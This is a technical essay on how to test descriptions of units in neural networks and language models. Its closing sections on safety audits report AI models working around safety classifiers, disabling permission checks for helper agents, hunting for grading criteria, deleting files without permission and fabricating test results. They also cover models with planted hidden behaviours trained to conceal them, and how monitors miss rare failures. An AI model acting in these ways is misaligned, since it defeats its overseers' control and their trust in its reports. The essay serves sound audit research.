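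Some units respond to several kinds of things and need a separate search for each. In *NeuroInspect*, Ju, Park and Lee (2023) describe a neuron in an image classifier whose top photographs did not reveal that it also responded to spiders. An ordinary synthetic image blended several of the neuron's features. They separated the features by maximizing the neuron's response together with the score for one class at a time. Maximizing the class score can be enough to produce a spider in the image, so the auditor should check that the neuron's own response is high.

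The auditor should decide when to stop before looking at the results, to avoid stopping at the first prompt that fits the expected label. For independent runs of the same kind, the probability that the next run beats all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1), barring ties. After 19 runs, it is 5%. A reasonable rule is to stop there if the activation ratio is above 1 and to change the method if it isn't. The probability applies only to the kind of run already tried, so the auditor should count runs separately for each new kind of starting point or prior. When comparing several units, the auditor can instead end each search at the same activation ratio, much as Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel did, so that the images don't differ just because one search went further.

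## Testing a description below the peak, on new inputs and by intervention

An input that strongly excites a unit suggests what the unit might encode, but it doesn't show which parts of the input the unit ignores or what would suppress it. To find out, an experimenter needs to test inputs that produce equal or weaker responses, test new inputs made to fit a description, and eventually change the unit itself.

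### Inputs that draw the same response

All the inputs that produce the same response in a unit form an *iso-response set*, or level set. Changing one input in the set into another leaves the unit's response the same.

*The iso-response method* (Gollisch and Herz, 2012) uses these sets to separate how a neuron combines the parts of a stimulus from how it turns the result into spikes. Suppose a sound contains two tones with strengths s₁ and s₂. Unit A adds the strengths and squares the sum, r = (s₁ + s₂)². Unit B squares each strength before adding, r = s₁² + s₂². When only one tone plays, both units respond with the square of its strength, so an experimenter who plays only one tone at a time can't tell them apart.

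A classic test of linearity compares the response to both tones together with the sum of the responses to each alone. When each tone has strength 1, either tone alone produces a response of 1 in both units, while the two together produce 4 in unit A and 2 in unit B. B therefore passes the test and A fails, even though A is the one that adds the tones linearly. *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons* gives a similar reason for using iso-response sets instead, which is that a firing threshold can make a neuron fail the classic test even if it adds its inputs perfectly.

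Units A and B can be told apart by the inputs that give a response of 1. For unit A, these inputs lie on a straight line that includes (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). For unit B, they lie on a circle that includes (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). A later step that depends only on the sum, such as a threshold, can change the response to all the inputs on a curve but can't change the curve's shape. Experimenters find these curves with a closed-loop search. They fix the ratio of the two tones, raise the volume until the neuron reaches the target response, and repeat with another ratio.

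Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, applied the idea to images. For one neuron in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a search for the peak ended at an image of a round, reddish-pink object. They then varied the image around this peak along two dimensions and traced the images that drew 80% of the maximum response. These formed a loop in which the object kept its shape but passed through almost every hue. The neuron also responded to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast. A description based only on the peak image would have included the colour, which hardly matters. Many of the other loops changed the image in ways that Wang and Ponce found hard to describe.

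They also studied an image classifier, where they could search the generator's whole code space for images G(z) with a chosen response c:

minimise |f(G(z)) − c| + β D(G(z), I*).

Here I* is the peak image and D measures how different two images look. The search favours images close to the peak when β is positive and distant images when β is negative. In the middle layers, searches from random starting points ended about 1.5 to 1.6 times as far from the peak as searches that started at the peak, and the ratio was larger in deeper layers. This suggests that deep units have several separate peaks, so a description of one peak will miss the others. The conclusion assumes that a search starting at a peak can reach every image connected to it at the same response level.

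For a plain sparse autoencoder latent, the iso-response sets in activation space can be found without a search. All activations a with the same value of w · a produce the same response, so the sets are flat surfaces perpendicular to the filter w. This doesn't tell us which texts fall on the same surface. An auditor can collect texts that activate the latent to about half its maximum and compare the ones that differ most. If they include poems, contracts and chat messages, the latent probably ignores genre.

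### What suppresses a unit

Many neurons in the visual cortex fire steadily even without a stimulus, so an image can lower their activity as well as raise it. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, examined both the strongest and the weakest responses of 438 neurons from V1 and 205 from V4. They considered a neuron suitable for studying suppression if its responses to a large set of photographs were not too skewed, which was true of 343 neurons in V1 and 166 in V4. For these neurons, the least exciting images were about as similar to one another as the most exciting images were. Such a neuron therefore prefers one kind of image and is suppressed by another, and a description of the first kind leaves out the second. Neurons that are almost silent at rest can't become much less active, so their least exciting images reveal little.

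The same problem occurs with latents. A ReLU latent outputs zero for most texts, so those texts all tie for the lowest rank. The auditor can still rank them by w · a + b, the value before the ReLU, which can be negative.

Suppression matters most when it occurs together with something that excites the latent. If a latent's sum rises by 3 when a text contains a threat and falls by 4 when the text appears to be fiction, the latent will activate on threats in emails but not in novels. The top-activating examples will all fit the label "threats" without revealing the exception. To find it, the auditor has to look for texts that fit the label but leave the latent inactive.

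### Examples from the top, middle and bottom

Labels usually come from top-activating examples, which may represent a small part of a latent's activity. Suppose a latent is active on 10,000 texts. Its activation is above 8 on 100 texts, all bomb threats. On the other 9,900, which are other kinds of urgent warnings, it is between 1 and 5. The top twenty examples would suggest the label "bomb threats", which fits only 1% of the texts that activate the latent. If half of the twenty examples came from activations between 1 and 5, the other warnings would be obvious.

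Bottom examples also help. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of explanation for latents from two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They gave a language model an explanation of a latent and two similar-looking images, and asked which image activated the latent more. Chance accuracy was 50%. They tested 1,000 latents for each combination of model and dataset, with five image pairs per latent.

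For DINOv3 latents on photographs of birds, accuracy was 62.8% with a written description based on the top examples, 66.3% with the top examples themselves, and 73.0% with both top and bottom examples. Across all eight combinations, the top examples beat the written description by 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points, so putting the pattern into words loses information. Adding bottom examples raised accuracy by a further 3.9 to 6.9 points on birds and cars, but only about 2 on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. Images within the bird and car datasets have more in common, so it is harder to guess from the top examples alone which shared property matters. None of the explanations included images from the middle of the range, so the study did not measure how much those would add.

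### Precision, recall and correlation

A description of a unit is a prediction that the unit will be active on inputs that fit the description and inactive on others. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 earlier studies into this common form. Let A be the set of texts that activate a latent and L the set of texts that its label fits.

- *Recall* is the share of A that is also in L.
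- *Precision* is the share of L that is also in A.
- *F1* combines the two, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A common method for graded activations is *simulation*. A language model uses the label to predict the latent's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

For example, suppose a collection of 10,000 texts includes 2,000 emails. Of these, 100 are phishing emails, and 20 of the phishing emails claim to come from a bank. A latent is active on all the phishing emails and no other texts. The table compares three labels for this latent. AUC measures how well a label ranks active texts above inactive ones, with ties counting half.

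| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Phishing emails" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| "Emails" | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 81% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| "Phishing emails from a bank" | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 | 99.2% | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The label "emails" has perfect recall, although the latent is inactive on 95% of emails. An auditor who used the latent as an email detector would be wrong about 1,900 texts. In one of the most common checks, human raters look at a unit's top-activating examples and decide whether the label fits them. This check would not reveal the mistake, because every top example of this latent is an email. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, the check measures only recall.

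### Which scores can detect a bad label

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks for the scores. They took a correct label for a unit and removed it from a random half of the inputs it fitted, which made it too narrow. Separately, they added the correct label to random inputs until it covered twice as many as before, which made it too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. They tested 18 scores on units from image and language models, and a score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in each check. It also had to meet this standard on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

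The table gives the share of real units for which some of the scores fell.

| Score | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation on half top examples, half random ones | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five scores passed: correlation, F1, cosine similarity, the overlap of A and L divided by their union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for instance, passed but is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

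Most of the failures occur because many units are rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on one text in 2,000 and its label matches exactly those texts. Changing the label so that it also matches an equal number of random other texts halves its precision, but the added texts make up only 0.05% of the collection. Accuracy therefore falls by only 0.0005, and AUC by about half as much. Sparse autoencoders are designed to produce latents that are rarely active, so these scores are poorly suited to testing their labels.

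Correlation itself passes, but many studies compute it on a sample made up half of top-activating examples and half of random ones. In the phishing example, such a sample might contain 25 active texts, all emails, and 25 inactive texts, five of them emails. The correlation between the label "emails" and the latent's activity would then be 0.82, compared with 0.20 in the whole collection.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that a purely random sample may contain nothing that activates a rare latent. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no active ones, in which case it can't be used to test a label for that latent.

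An auditor can sample active texts heavily and then weight each text by the number of texts it represents. In the phishing example, each sampled active text represents 4 texts and each inactive one represents 396. The five inactive emails then count as 1,980, and the estimated precision is again about 0.05. But a small random sample can miss a less common error. If a label also fits 2% of the inactive texts, its precision is about one third, yet a random sample of 25 inactive texts will include none of them 60% of the time. The auditor should therefore also search the collection for texts that fit the label and check how many of them activate the latent.

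Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose function they knew, such as the class outputs of an image classifier. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best, at 0.88. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation scored 0.66 when half the examples were top-activating and half were random. Precision fails one of the sanity checks but scored 0.80, close to F1's 0.81, so a score that fails a check can still be informative when the rival labels aren't much narrower than the right one.

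### Scores that change when the latent doesn't

Scores can be unstable even when the formula is suitable. In the same study that found scores depend on the corpus, van der Ben and colleagues also changed other parts of the procedure one at a time: the random draw of example texts, the language model that writes the label, and the wording of the label. Besides simulation, they examined *detection*, in which a language model uses the label to sort texts by whether they activate the latent, and *fuzzing*, in which it judges whether the right tokens have been highlighted. Reliability is again the share of score variation due to stable differences between latents, and estimates can fall slightly below 0.

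The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and the second is for the larger Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

When texts were redrawn at random from the same corpus, simulation scores gave no reliable information about which latents had good labels. This problem was not visible in the averages. On Pythia, for example, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, while individual latents moved up and down the ranking. The labels also kept similar meanings while their scores changed, so an auditor can't detect the problem by checking whether the labels agree.

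Detection was the most reliable score overall, but it is an AUC computed on top-activating texts and random inactive ones. In the phishing example, the broad label "emails" would score about 0.90 every time. An auditor who wants to rely on a particular latent should score its label on several independent draws, using a score that penalises broad labels, and report the spread as well as the average.

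A high average score over many latents can also mislead because it can hide poor labels on the latents that contribute most to the total activation. Zhang and Wang found that these latents tend to be less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. In autoencoders with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input.

A low score also doesn't show whether the problem is the label or the latent. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate labels that miss a shared context or word form from latents whose examples have no coherent pattern. A better label would help only in the first case. Their tool compares labels and scores from several language models, but leaves the decision to a person because the models may agree for the wrong reasons.

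### New images made from a description

A description can also be tested on inputs that nobody had when writing it. This is how Lad and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in V1 and V4:

1. They trained a *digital twin*, a network that predicts each neuron's firing in response to an image, on recordings from monkeys. They then ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through it.
2. For each neuron, they took the 15 photographs with the highest predicted response and, for neurons that an image can suppress, the 15 with the lowest. A language model described every photograph in a detailed paragraph, then condensed the paragraphs for each set into a short hypothesis.
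3. The language model turned each hypothesis into several prompts, and an image generator made new images from them.
4. They moved, rotated and resized each new image to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. As a control, they did the same with random photographs.

The hypotheses for V1 described oriented edges and fine or coarse stripes. Physiologists have known for decades that V1 neurons respond to these patterns, but nobody had told the language model this. The hypotheses for V4 described combinations of shape, colour and texture, such as a glossy, eye-like form.

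A hypothesis passed if at least one of its images beat a given percentage of the photographs. The table shows how many neurons passed.

| Test | V4, images from hypothesis | V4, random images | V1, images from hypothesis | V1, random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response above 95% of photographs | 96.1% | 8.8% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| Response above 99% of photographs | 84.4% | 0% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| Response below 95% of photographs | 97.6% | 13.3% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

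The gap between the hypotheses and the random images is too large for the repositioning to explain. But each hypothesis came from only 15 of the 1.2 million photographs, while 60,000 lie above the 95% mark, so a description could miss much of what makes those 15 exceptional and still pass. A description also needs only one successful image, so a fairly broad one can pass if one of its images happens to include the right detail. The test doesn't show whether the neuron responds to other things as well.

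Results were weakest for suppression in V1. Lad and colleagues suggest that the images that suppress a V1 neuron may be too varied for one description to cover. Another possibility is that language and image generators aren't precise enough about angles and stripe widths.

### Testing a model of the neuron

Lad and colleagues tested the new images made from each hypothesis on the digital twin, not on the monkeys. They had also used the twin to choose the photographs behind each hypothesis, so an error in its predictions for a neuron can both produce a wrong hypothesis and make that hypothesis pass the test.

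The study included only neurons whose average recorded response to new photographs correlated above 0.4 with the twin's predictions. That left 84% of the V1 neurons and 52% of the V4 neurons. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to only 16% of the variance, so the twin leaves most of the variation in response unexplained for neurons near the cut-off. The results also don't cover the V4 neurons that the twin predicted badly, which may be the hardest to describe.

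The twin for V4 builds on a network trained on ImageNet, the photographs also come from ImageNet, and the language model and image generator were trained on data that overlaps heavily with it. Features common in such photographs are therefore easy to describe and draw, and easy for the twin to recognise. These shared biases can't explain the whole result, because the random images pass through the same twin and still do much worse. Lad and colleagues recommend repeating the test with images unlike ImageNet photographs, twins trained on other data, and living neurons.

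*Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex* (Grosbard, Geva and Yovel, 2026) describes the features that drive individual voxels in the human brain, which are cubes of tissue about a millimetre wide, measured with fMRI. The researchers edited images to add or remove a described feature, and the predicted activity moved in the expected direction. This is better evidence than a strong response to an entirely new image, because much of the picture stays the same. But a model again supplied the responses, and on average it explained 30% of the variance in the recordings. The method also recovered the preferences of artificial units when the researchers had set those preferences themselves.

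### New texts written from a label

An auditor of an AI model can run every test on the real unit, so they don't need a digital twin. A language model writes texts that fit the label, and the auditor runs them through the audited model to see whether they activate the latent.

Labels often fail this test. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. One latent in Gemma 2 9B had a label about coding syntax and web development, but a text about adding a button to a web page, which fitted that label, produced an activation of zero. A text written from a more specific label, which mentioned the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, produced an activation of 135.5, well above the website's recorded maximum of 80.6. In Llama 3.1 8B, a label described a latent as responding to verbs such as "checks" and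 "signs". A sentence full of such verbs didn't activate it, but a list of invented film titles containing the word "Hates" did.

He et al. use *generative accuracy* to measure how reliably texts written from a label activate the latent. Across six layers in three models, the website's standard labels scored between 16% and 38%. The website's labels from two stronger language models scored between 19% and 56%.

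They then trained a model to write better labels. The model proposed several labels for a latent, and another language model wrote texts from each one. A label's score was the strongest activation its texts produced, and training favoured labels with higher scores. The trained model's generative accuracy was between 27% and 58%, the highest in all six layers.

This training may also reward labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues show that tests on generated inputs can't measure recall properly, because the new inputs carry only the labels used to make them. In the phishing example, every text written from "phishing emails from a bank" would activate the latent, so the label would get a perfect score while missing 80% of the active texts. The latent for "Hates" in film titles may also respond to the word outside titles, which the auditor can check by running the model on ordinary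 texts that contain it.

Generated texts and top-activating examples therefore complement each other, because top examples expose only labels that are too narrow and generated texts expose only labels that are too broad. When a latent fails to activate on some generated texts, the label may be too broad, or it may be correct and the latent may miss some texts that fit it, as Tian and colleagues found can happen. If the texts that fail have something in common, the label probably needs an exception. If they look just like the successful ones, the latent is probably an unreliable detector.

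### Ablation and steering

Even a label that perfectly predicts a latent's activity doesn't show what the model does with the latent. In Gemma 2 9B, He and colleagues separately scored how well their labels described the inputs that activate a latent and its effect on the model's output. In layers 70% and 90% of the way through the model, the input score stayed above 80%, but the output score fell to its lowest level.

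Two interventions can test a unit's effect on the model's behaviour. In *ablation*, the experimenter removes the unit's activity, for instance by setting it to zero, to see which behaviours depend on it. In *steering*, the experimenter increases the unit's activity to see whether this can produce a behaviour.

Either test can miss a real role. Suppose a model refuses a request if either of two latents is active, and a harmful request activates both. Ablating either latent alone changes nothing, but ablating both stops the refusal. The value that replaces the activity matters too. Zero is normal for a sparse latent, but the projection onto a direction in activation space may always be between 48 and 52. Setting that projection to zero puts the model in a state that no input produces, so a change in behaviour might come from the unusual state rather than the missing information. Setting the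 projection to its average instead avoids this.

Steering can also help identify what a latent represents, especially when two latents are active in the same places. Gu and colleagues studied pairs of latents that responded to nearly the same regions of nearly the same images. They changed one latent's activity in the image model and used a decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture. For one pair, the pictures showed that one latent controlled whether a pattern was present and the other controlled how dense it was.

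They changed a latent's activity from z to γz by adding (γ − 1)z times its decoder vector to the original activations. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's altered output would be simpler, but it would also introduce the autoencoder's reconstruction errors, and the experimenter couldn't tell their effects from the latent's.

In the test with pairs of images, adding these pictures to the top examples raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 points in seven of the eight combinations and lowered it by 3.3 points in the eighth. With 5,000 pairs per combination, chance would typically move each figure by about 0.7 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. Bottom examples, which the auditor gets from a pass over the dataset, helped more in every combination.

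### How patching can mislead

*Activation patching* is a more precise intervention. The experimenter runs a model on one input, stores the activity of one part of the model, and inserts that activity into the same part while the model processes another input. For instance, the first prompt might ask which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and the second might ask the same about the Colosseum. If patching changes the second answer from Rome to Paris, the part probably carries information about the landmark or its location.

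The experimenter can also patch a single direction v of length 1. Let a_A and a_B be the activations for the two inputs. The patched activation is

a_B + (v · a_A − v · a_B) v,

which gives the second input the first one's value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't normally use the direction. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

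h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The first unit carries x but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third copies x to the output.

Now suppose the input is 1 and we patch in the value from an input of 5 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which involves only the first two units. The hidden activity changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the network's output for an input of 5, although the patch did not change the third unit, which does the copying. Patching the first unit alone has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching the second alone has no effect because its value is zero for both inputs. Patching along v works because the first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds part of that difference to the second unit, giving it a value it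 never normally has.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which two people go somewhere and one of them gives something to the other. The patches came from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, and the researchers measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A score of 100% means the preference disappeared.

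| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| All hidden activity in the layer-8 MLP | −8% |
| One direction in that activity | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part the output ignores | 13.5% |
| Only the part the output ignores | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that downstream weights ignore | 127.5% |

An MLP is a block of ordinary artificial neurons within a layer, and the residual stream is the running total that all layers read from and add to. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer, so it is odd that one direction within it had such a large effect. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect when the corresponding part was removed, as one would expect if the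 model uses that direction.

Such misleading directions are probably common in MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP's hidden activity has 3,072 dimensions but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activity have no effect on the output. Activity along some of these dimensions will usually differ between any two inputs. An experimenter who searches for the direction that changes the output most when patched, as Makelov and colleagues did, is likely to find a mixture of a direction with no effect and one that is normally inactive.

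The word "illusion" needs some care because, in the three-unit network, one can rotate the coordinates of the hidden layer so that the misleading direction carries the signal. The choice between the two descriptions is then arbitrary. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activity from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components also holds the information in a form that normally cancels out.

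An auditor who finds that patching a direction in an MLP changes a model's behaviour should therefore also patch the activity of the whole MLP and, separately, only the part of the direction that can affect the MLP's output. If neither patch has much effect, the direction probably isn't how the model normally controls that behaviour.

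## Judging what the evidence supports in a safety audit

A physiologist mapping a neuron usually wants to know what drives it under ordinary conditions, but an auditor has to judge whether a model will do something harmful once people use it. The harmful behaviour may be very rare, the auditor's texts may differ from the ones users write, and the model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. An accurate description of a unit doesn't solve any of these problems.

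### Triggers and failures too rare to sample

Suppose a latent responds to a phrase that occurs once in 10 million tokens. A sample of 1 million tokens contains 0.1 occurrences on average, so the probability that it contains none is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. In that case, the auditor will label the latent from whatever weaker activity the sample contains, or conclude that it is never active. The auditor needs 30 million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing the phrase at least once, and about 200 million to collect 20 examples.

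Tests of behaviour have a similar limit. If a model fails each of n independent tests with probability p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A rate that low could still produce up to about 10,000 failures in 10 million conversations.

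This bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and it assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor makes 3,000 tests by rewording 30 scenarios, and failure depends on the scenario, the evidence is closer to what 30 tests would give, and the bound rises to about 10%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report published with the models, describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic found these cases in fewer than 0.01% of the internal completions it monitored. A random sample of 1,000 completions would have at least a 90% chance of missing behaviour that rare.

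Auditors can improve their chances of finding failures by searching for them deliberately. Anthropic's automated audit of the same model started from about 2,100 written scenarios, each explored by two investigator models. But the failure rate in such scenarios is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

A model could also exploit the difference in scale by misbehaving at random on a tiny fraction of occasions. In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview and two earlier models could do this by telling them to take a harmless action 1% of the time and drawing 4,000 samples in each setting. The models never took the action unless the prompt contained a random identifier or a recipe for generating randomness, and even then they took it only 0.05% to 0.55% of the time. This is evidence against random misbehaviour in those models, but a model could still misbehave in response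 to a rare phrase in the input, which requires no randomness.

### What an alarm is worth when true cases are rare

Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations contain deception, and that a latent is active in 90% of these and in 0.1% of the rest. If auditors flag every conversation in which the latent is active, they will catch 90 deceptive conversations but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations will be deceptive. The same latent would look excellent on a balanced test set of 500 deceptive and 500 honest conversations, where it would typically flag about 450 of the deceptive ones and at most one or two of the honest ones.

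The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million for half of the alarms to be right. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is that low would take more than 300,000 honest conversations with no false alarms.

The latent can still help an auditor decide what to read. It reduces 10 million conversations to about 10,000 and raises the share of true cases from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 112. A second check that keeps 90% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones would leave 81 true cases and 100 false ones. This assumes that the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the latent's, but a probe on the same activations might flag the same crime stories that the latent wrongly flagged.

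### Neuroscience methods on a chip with a known design

Researchers can test whether a method leads to the right description by trying it on a system they already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. The researchers could record and alter all 3,510 of its transistors without noise while it started up one of three video games.

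Jonas and Kording studied a microprocessor running video games. They treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors showed strong tuning to brightness, but none of the five they present as examples is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game, which affect both the picture and the transistors. More data from the same games would have smoothed the tuning curves without removing this confound.

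"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also reports the effect of disabling a chip's transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others, because they perform simple operations, such as parts of addition, that one game needed and another didn't. It would therefore be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". An auditor who finds that ablating a latent stops one harmful behaviour could make the same mistake by calling it the latent for that behaviour.

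Other methods gave partly correct results. One analysis tested whether past activity in some regions of the chip predicted activity in others. It correctly found that the registers, which hold small pieces of data, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but for one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another analysis summarised the chip's activity with six components. Some of these closely followed the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, so researchers could read those signals from the activity, but this did little to explain how the chip computes.

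Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study is better evidence against careless use of these methods than against stimulus mapping in general. They watched the chip start three games and never varied its inputs systematically. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They caution against generalising from a processor to a brain, and the same caution applies to language models, which nobody designed part by part.

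### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Language models offer a closer test, because researchers can train a hidden behaviour into a model and then see whether an auditor finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 such models, made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to it.

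The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and, depending on the condition, use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
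| Having the model write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or change internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models that had received the more effective training against confession.

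Sparse autoencoder latents gave little benefit overall but helped in one case. With chat alone, the agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a list of active latents, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. If the tool made no difference, a split at least this favourable would occur less than 1% of the time. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from 56 models, so chance could have contributed. The agent did better on the same model with three other tools, succeeding 14 or 15 times with each.

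The way the researchers used the latents may explain some of the failures. They ran 50 general questions through each model and listed the 50 most active latents at each token, leaving out tokens where those latents had no common theme. If a behaviour appears only when the user claims to work at Anthropic, general questions may never activate the relevant latents. No internal tool helped expose that behaviour. Having the model write user messages exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the invented users mentioned Anthropic. The autoencoder was also trained on the ordinary Llama model, so it may have lacked latents for what the models learned later.

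Even relevant latents didn't always lead the agent to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. Latents for the input and output formats of programming contests were active, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they hadn't engaged in, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. A confession produced by steering therefore needs separate evidence from the unsteered model.

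These results could understate or overstate what auditors can learn from units. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5, which is a small model by late 2026 standards, might make better use of the same latents. But training on one narrow behaviour tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations, so behaviours that arise more gradually may be harder to find. The benchmark also can't measure false accusations, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and wrong guesses aren't penalised.

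Human teams have taken part in similar exercises, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. In an audit by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a planted objective of exploiting errors in the model's reward. In a study by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access, which gives no view of a model's internals, was not enough to identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

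### What system cards claim from latents

In February 2026, Anthropic described its use of latents and related methods in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 as an experiment. By April, it was using latents to monitor the training of Mythos Preview on a large scale. It built contrasting pairs of texts to identify latents for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and evaluation awareness. It then recorded each latent's highest activation on sampled training transcripts and flagged transcripts where this exceeded the 99th percentile of a reference set. A language model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the latent was active for uninteresting reasons, such as Mythos Preview reading about deception or writing fiction. People read the most worrying of the remaining groups.

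This process uses latents to choose which transcripts to read. That is appropriate because a threshold at the 99th percentile flags about one transcript in a hundred on data like the reference set, even if nothing is wrong. The evidence of misconduct therefore comes from reading the transcripts, not from the number of flags. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work, which it found.

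Anthropic also investigated how latents affect destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. It cut off real coding sessions just before such an action and let an early version of the model continue, with and without steering. Steering with latents related to rule-breaking made the action more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently because these latents could also draw the model's attention to the risk. An auditor therefore can't infer from the label "rule-breaking" whether suppressing a latent would make the model safer.

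In another session, a safety classifier blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Latents for evasion and policy violation were active, although the model's text mentioned neither. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the workaround, but did not conclude that the model thought the workaround was wrong. Anthropic was less cautious in its June summary for Claude Mythos 5, writing that its analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". The evidence described for Mythos Preview would support only the narrower claim that latents for rule-breaking are active during rule-breaking and can affect it.

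More recent cards rely on *natural language autoencoders*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system in which one part describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from those words alone. This method doesn't require choosing latents beforehand, but Anthropic warns that a description may contain invented details. In one example from the Mythos 5.1 card, the model had no tools for running code but reported that a game strategy had won "in my runs". The readout at those tokens described the result as fabricated, which suggests that the activations contained the information that no test had taken place. Readouts from honest test reports would show how often the method wrongly describes results as fabricated.

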